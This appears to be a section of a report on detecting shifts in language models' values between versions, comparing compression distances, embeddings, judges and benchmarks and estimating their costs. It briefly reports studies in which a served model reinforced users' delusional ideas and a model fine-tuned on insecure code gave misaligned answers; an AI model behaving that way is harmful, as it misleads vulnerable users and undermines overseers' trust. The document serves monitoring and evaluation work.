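Ordinary releases change models' moral and political answers too, usually by less. According to Kaplan, *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations and their societal implications* (Naser, 2026) tracked changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that moral judgments moved further from a human baseline as each major provider's models became more capable, but calls the results preliminary because the sample was small.

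*"Turning right"?* gave several versions of ChatGPT the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on a left-right and a libertarian-authoritarian scale. In more than 3,000 tests, newer versions were still on the libertarian left but significantly further right than older ones. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a fixed group of trust benchmarks on three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models. Scores moved between successive generations by much more than they would have if nothing had changed.

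A model's values can also shift without a change in its name. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied 20-turn conversations in which another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-5 graded the replies for harmful behaviors, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones, such as disagreeing or referring the user to outside help. In August 2025, the model OpenAI served as gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior. In early October, the model served under the same name showed far more helpful behavior than harmful behavior.

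The August results came from SpiralBench, an existing benchmark, and the October results came from Kirgis and colleagues' own tests, so a difference in procedure could have contributed to the reversal. But the results for GPT-4o barely changed between the two rounds, so procedure probably doesn't explain all of it. The comparison uses only 14 opening prompts.

A reversal this large would probably have changed the vocabulary of the replies enough for a compressor to detect it. But E is the same whichever version comes first, so it cannot show whether a model has started or stopped encouraging delusions. The political test and the graded conversations both show the direction of the change, which is usually what an evaluator needs to know first.

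### Could better prompts help?

Nobody appears to have published a test of prompts designed to make value shifts easier for a compressor to detect. Kaplan's stored replies would suit a first test, because every copy answered each wording twice and the judge's labels are public. Researchers can request the texts of the self-interest and oversight replies.

Shorter answers would make a reversal stand out more. If responses had 10 bytes of shared content and 30 bytes of their own, a tenth of the earlier amounts, adding "not" to each new response would give an E of 0.16 instead of 0.018. The 0.16 figure assumes that the compressor's fixed overhead has already been subtracted from the file sizes and that the compressor can find matches in such short texts, which gzip often cannot. To get short answers, an evaluator could ask for one sentence with a verdict and a reason, and forbid greetings.

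If the answers are restricted further, to only "accept" or "refuse", the compressor is unnecessary. If the distance is 0 for matching answers and 1 for different ones, and the share of "accept" goes from p to q, then E is exactly 2(p − q)². Counting the answers gives p − q directly, including its sign.

Forced answers may also not reflect the model's usual behavior. A model that would normally decline to take sides has to pick one, so forced answers can't show whether a new version abstains more or less often. Jeong and colleagues found that small models with instruction training can become less fair when they have to choose. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) warns that asking for a label instead of free advice may change what a model treats as relevant. The GPT-4o copy trained on insecure code also gave more misaligned answers when Betley and colleagues asked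 for them in the data format JSON or as Python strings.

The evaluator could also keep free-form answers but group the prompts by value, such as honesty or obedience to the operator. Each group would need its own E, tested at a stricter significance level. The evaluator could add neutral prompts of similar length and form, such as a request for advice on storing apples. A new greeting or a preference for lists should raise E for all groups, while a change in honesty should raise it mainly for the prompts about honesty. The difference between groups would be better evidence of a value shift than any single distance, though a change in the model's knowledge of one group's topics could also produce it.

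This design requires the evaluator to choose which values to test, so it loses the advantage of not having to guess which ones might change. Once the evaluator has written questions about honesty, a judge can label the same responses to show whether the model has become more or less honest.

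## What does each method cost?

Most of the cost of a compression-based drift test comes from generating the responses, not compressing them. For example, a test with 100 prompts and 50 responses per prompt from each of the two versions requires 10,000 responses.

### Generating the responses

Suppose each prompt has 200 characters and each response has 2,000. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates that a token is about four characters of English, so the test uses 0.5 million tokens of input and 5 million of output. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* gives the price of a cheap model, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the price of a leading one. The last column includes the cost of 1,500 tokens of reasoning before each response, charged at the output price.

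| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | 10,000 responses | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $2.55 | $10.05 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $204 | $804 |

The figures would be the same at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40, and OpenAI charges $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic takes 50% off batches of requests that can wait, and a delay is usually acceptable in a drift test.

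The assumed length is on the high side. Three quarters of the responses in Tieman and Markou's collection were at most 1,289 bytes long, and at the median length of 653 bytes, the leading model would cost about $69.

Such prices go out of date quickly. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% in July 2026, to $0.20 and $1.20. The cost of this test fell from about $30 to $6.10, and it is now $2.55 with GPT-6 Luna.

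### Compressing every pair

Each prompt has 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of one old and one new response, plus 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs within each version. Over 100 prompts, that makes 250,000 cross-version and 245,000 within-version comparisons. Each group takes about 25 seconds at 0.1 milliseconds per comparison, or about four minutes at 1 millisecond. Each of the 10,000 responses also has to be compressed once on its own. The permutation test adds no compression.

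Timings from Hurwitz and colleagues suggest that this range is realistic. On a single thread of an Apple M1 Max, classifying one image by NCD took 2.68 ms with 10 training images, 24.24 ms with 100 and 228.08 ms with 1,000, or about a quarter of a millisecond per comparison. Two joined responses of 2,000 characters are longer than those small images, and Hurwitz and colleagues did not time PPMd, so an evaluator should time a few hundred pairs before planning a large test.

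The byte-shuffling control multiplies the work by 21. Each response has 20 shuffled copies, and each copy is compared with the same-numbered copy of the other response, which adds 20 comparisons to every real one. Averaging over both orders of joining the responses nearly doubles the total.

### Ways to compress less

The table counts every call to the compressor, including those for single responses, and assumes that all calls take equally long.

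| Method | Compressor calls | At 0.1 ms | At 1 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCD, all pairs | 505,000 | 51 seconds | 8.4 minutes |
| NCD, all pairs, with shuffling | 10.6 million | 18 minutes | 2.9 hours |
| NCD, one-to-one pairs | 20,000 | 2 seconds | 20 seconds |
| NCD, one-to-one pairs, with shuffling | 420,000 | 42 seconds | 7 minutes |
| Lempel-Ziv Jaccard distance | 10,000 | 1 second | 10 seconds |
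| Trained dictionary | 7,500 | 0.8 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

Tieman and Markou paired responses one to one, comparing the first response of one model with the first of the other, and so on. For 703 pairs of models, this took about 3.5 million comparisons before shuffling, whereas comparing all pairs of responses would have taken 176 million. Two versions need 5,000 comparisons between them, plus 5,000 within versions if each version's first 25 responses are compared with its last 25.

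One-to-one pairing does not fit the permutation test well, because reshuffling the labels turns some cross-version pairs into within-version pairs and requires uncomputed distances. A compromise is to divide the responses to each prompt into 25 blocks of two old and two new ones, and to reshuffle labels only within blocks. Each block has six distances, so the whole test needs 15,000 comparisons instead of 495,000. The result is noisier because the test ignores most of the available pairs.

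Hurwitz and colleagues compare the methods by how the number of compressor calls grows with the number of texts, n:

| Method | Compressor calls | Input to each call |
|---|---|---|
| NCD with nearest neighbors | proportional to n² | two texts |
| Lempel-Ziv Jaccard distance | proportional to n | one text |
| Conditional code length after a pool | proportional to n × number of classes | the pool and one text |
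| Conditional code length with a trained dictionary | proportional to n × number of classes | one text |

A drift test avoids most of the n² growth because it only compares responses to the same prompt. Doubling the number of prompts doubles the number of comparisons, but doubling the responses per prompt roughly quadruples it. Comparing all 10,000 responses with one another, regardless of prompt, would take 50 million comparisons, or 14 hours at 1 millisecond each.

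The Lempel-Ziv Jaccard distance also has to compare 495,000 pairs of substring sets, which the timings above don't include. Hurwitz and colleagues point out that ordinary NCD programs needlessly recompress x from the beginning for every C(xy). Saving the compressor's state after x would roughly halve the work when responses are about equally long.

The dictionary figure assumes that a monitor trains on half of the old responses and compresses the other 7,500 responses once each. Training adds some time, but only once. In Hurwitz and colleagues' tests on news items, computing conditional code length took 0.23 ms per query with 1,000 training texts and 1.22 ms with the full collection.

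### Does generating cost more than compressing?

Anthropic also charges for computing time, renting out containers for running code at $0.05 an hour beyond a free allowance. If such a container is as fast as the table assumes, comparing all the pairs costs less than one cent at 1 millisecond per call, and about 15 cents with shuffling. Generating the responses costs 17 times as much as the calculation with shuffling if the cheap model is used, and about 1,400 times as much with the leading model. Tieman and Markou likewise say the cost of generation, not compression, limited how deeply they sampled.

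Compression can cost more than generation in a very large test, because the cost of generation grows in proportion to the number of responses per prompt, while the cost of all-pairs compression grows with the square of that number. With shuffling and 1 millisecond per call, the two costs are equal at about 870 responses per prompt from each version for the cheap model and about 70,000 for the leading model.

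A slow compressor can make large comparisons impractical. Context tree weighting was so slow that Tieman and Markou limited their first comparison of compressors to a small part of their collection.

For a planned test, using a cheaper distance saves almost nothing. The responses cost $204 and the embedding costs 65 cents, so an evaluator has no financial reason to prefer gzip.

### Embeddings, judges and benchmarks

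OpenAI lists *text-embedding-3-large* at $0.13 per million tokens and the smaller version at $0.02. For a judge, the table assumes that it reads 300 tokens of instructions, the 50-token prompt and the 500-token response, then writes a 20-token label. The last column applies the same rates to a million responses from a production log.

| Measurement | 10,000 responses | 1 million logged responses |
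|---|---|---|
| Trained dictionary, 1 ms per call | under $0.01 | $0.01 |
| NCD, all pairs for each prompt, with shuffling | $0.15 | – |
| text-embedding-3-small | $0.10 | $10 |
| text-embedding-3-large | $0.65 | $65 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 as judge | $0.95 | $95 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 as judge | $76 | $7,600 |

Having the leading judge explain its labels raises the cost of labeling the 10,000 responses from $76 to $148, because each label then takes 200 tokens instead of 20.

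The judge can still be the cheapest way to find a rare change. In the earlier example, where 1% of responses changed, the drift statistic needed about 100,000 responses from each version, which cost $4,080 in total with the leading model. A reliable judge needed about 300, which cost about $8 to generate and label with the same model.

A benchmark cannot score the 10,000 responses if the prompts have no right answers, so it requires new responses. Running 500 questions once on each version, at the same lengths, costs $0.26 with the cheap model and $20.40 with the leading one, and a program can score the answers for almost nothing. Multiple-choice questions are cheaper still if the model answers without reasoning. The 100 algebra questions that Chauvin and colleagues used for comparison took about 210,000 input and 9,900 output tokens for ten runs on each side, or about $2 at the leading model's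 prices.

### Responses that already exist

The compressor's low price matters most when someone else has already paid for the responses. A company that logs a million responses a day could compress each day's responses with a dictionary in about 17 minutes on one processor core, for about a cent. Embedding them would cost $10 to $65 a day, and judging them would cost $95 to $7,600.

This applies to the dictionary but not to the NCD over all pairs. A million responses form 500 billion pairs, and comparing them at 1 millisecond per pair would take one core 16 years. The company could compare only responses to identical prompts, but customers rarely send the same prompt 50 times.

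Since logs also reflect changes in what customers ask, it makes sense to run the dictionary on every response and pay for embeddings or a judge only for those that compress unusually badly. Alternatively, a cheap judge can label a random 10,000 of the million responses for 95 cents, so the dictionary has a clear advantage only if the problem is too rare to appear in the sample and the wording is unusual.

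### Tests that use a few tokens

The dedicated change detectors save money by generating very few tokens. Chauvin and colleagues' log-probability tracking uses 28 input and 20 output tokens for a complete test, compared with about 29,000 and 20,000 for model equality testing. They estimate that, at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, a year of hourly monitoring costs $0.14 with log-probability tracking, $146 with model equality testing, and $332 with the algebra questions.

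Those yearly figures are for sending each prompt once an hour, but a complete test compares ten samples with ten others. Collecting ten new samples every hour would cost about ten times as much, which is still only $1.40 a year for log-probability tracking.

At the same prices, the border-input test costs $2.20 a year, while model equality testing at temperature 0, the closest competitor that needs only text, costs $67. On the cheap commercial endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored, hourly checks would average $0.52 per endpoint per year, after an initial cost of less than half a cent to find the border inputs. Checks cost more for models whose reasoning cannot be turned off.

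Generating 5,000 full responses every hour would cost about $269,000 a year at those prices, and generating them once a day would cost about $11,000 a year. Chauvin and colleagues mention a smaller-scale project, DailyBench, that monitored five models with a benchmark and stopped after 40 days because of the cost.

### Hours of human work

People's time can cost more than all of this. The following estimates assume $50 an hour.

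A judged question set is expensive to write. If a question and its paraphrases take an hour to write and test, a set of 30 like Kaplan's costs $1,500. Someone also has to check the judge, and labeling 200 replies by hand at a minute each takes over three hours and costs about $170. If the judge agrees with 96% of the labels, as Kaplan's did on clear replies, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. A new judge model or set of questions requires another check.

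The NCD avoids this work, but after a significant result someone has to read the responses to find out what changed. Reading 100 pairs at two minutes each takes 3 hours and 20 minutes and costs about $170, more than a thousand times the cost of compressing them. A daily test at the 5% level produces about 18 false alarms a year, which would cost about $3,000 to investigate.

Cheap monitors also have the drawback of raising frequent alarms. Chauvin and colleagues, who tracked endpoints by their log probabilities, found between 0.8 and 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at six of the providers. At those rates, someone who watches 20 endpoints should expect roughly 16 to 44 alarms a year, even without false ones.

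Investigating an alarm also requires saved responses from the old version. Collecting 5,000 of them in advance costs $102 with the leading model or $1.28 with the cheap one, and they take up about 10 megabytes.
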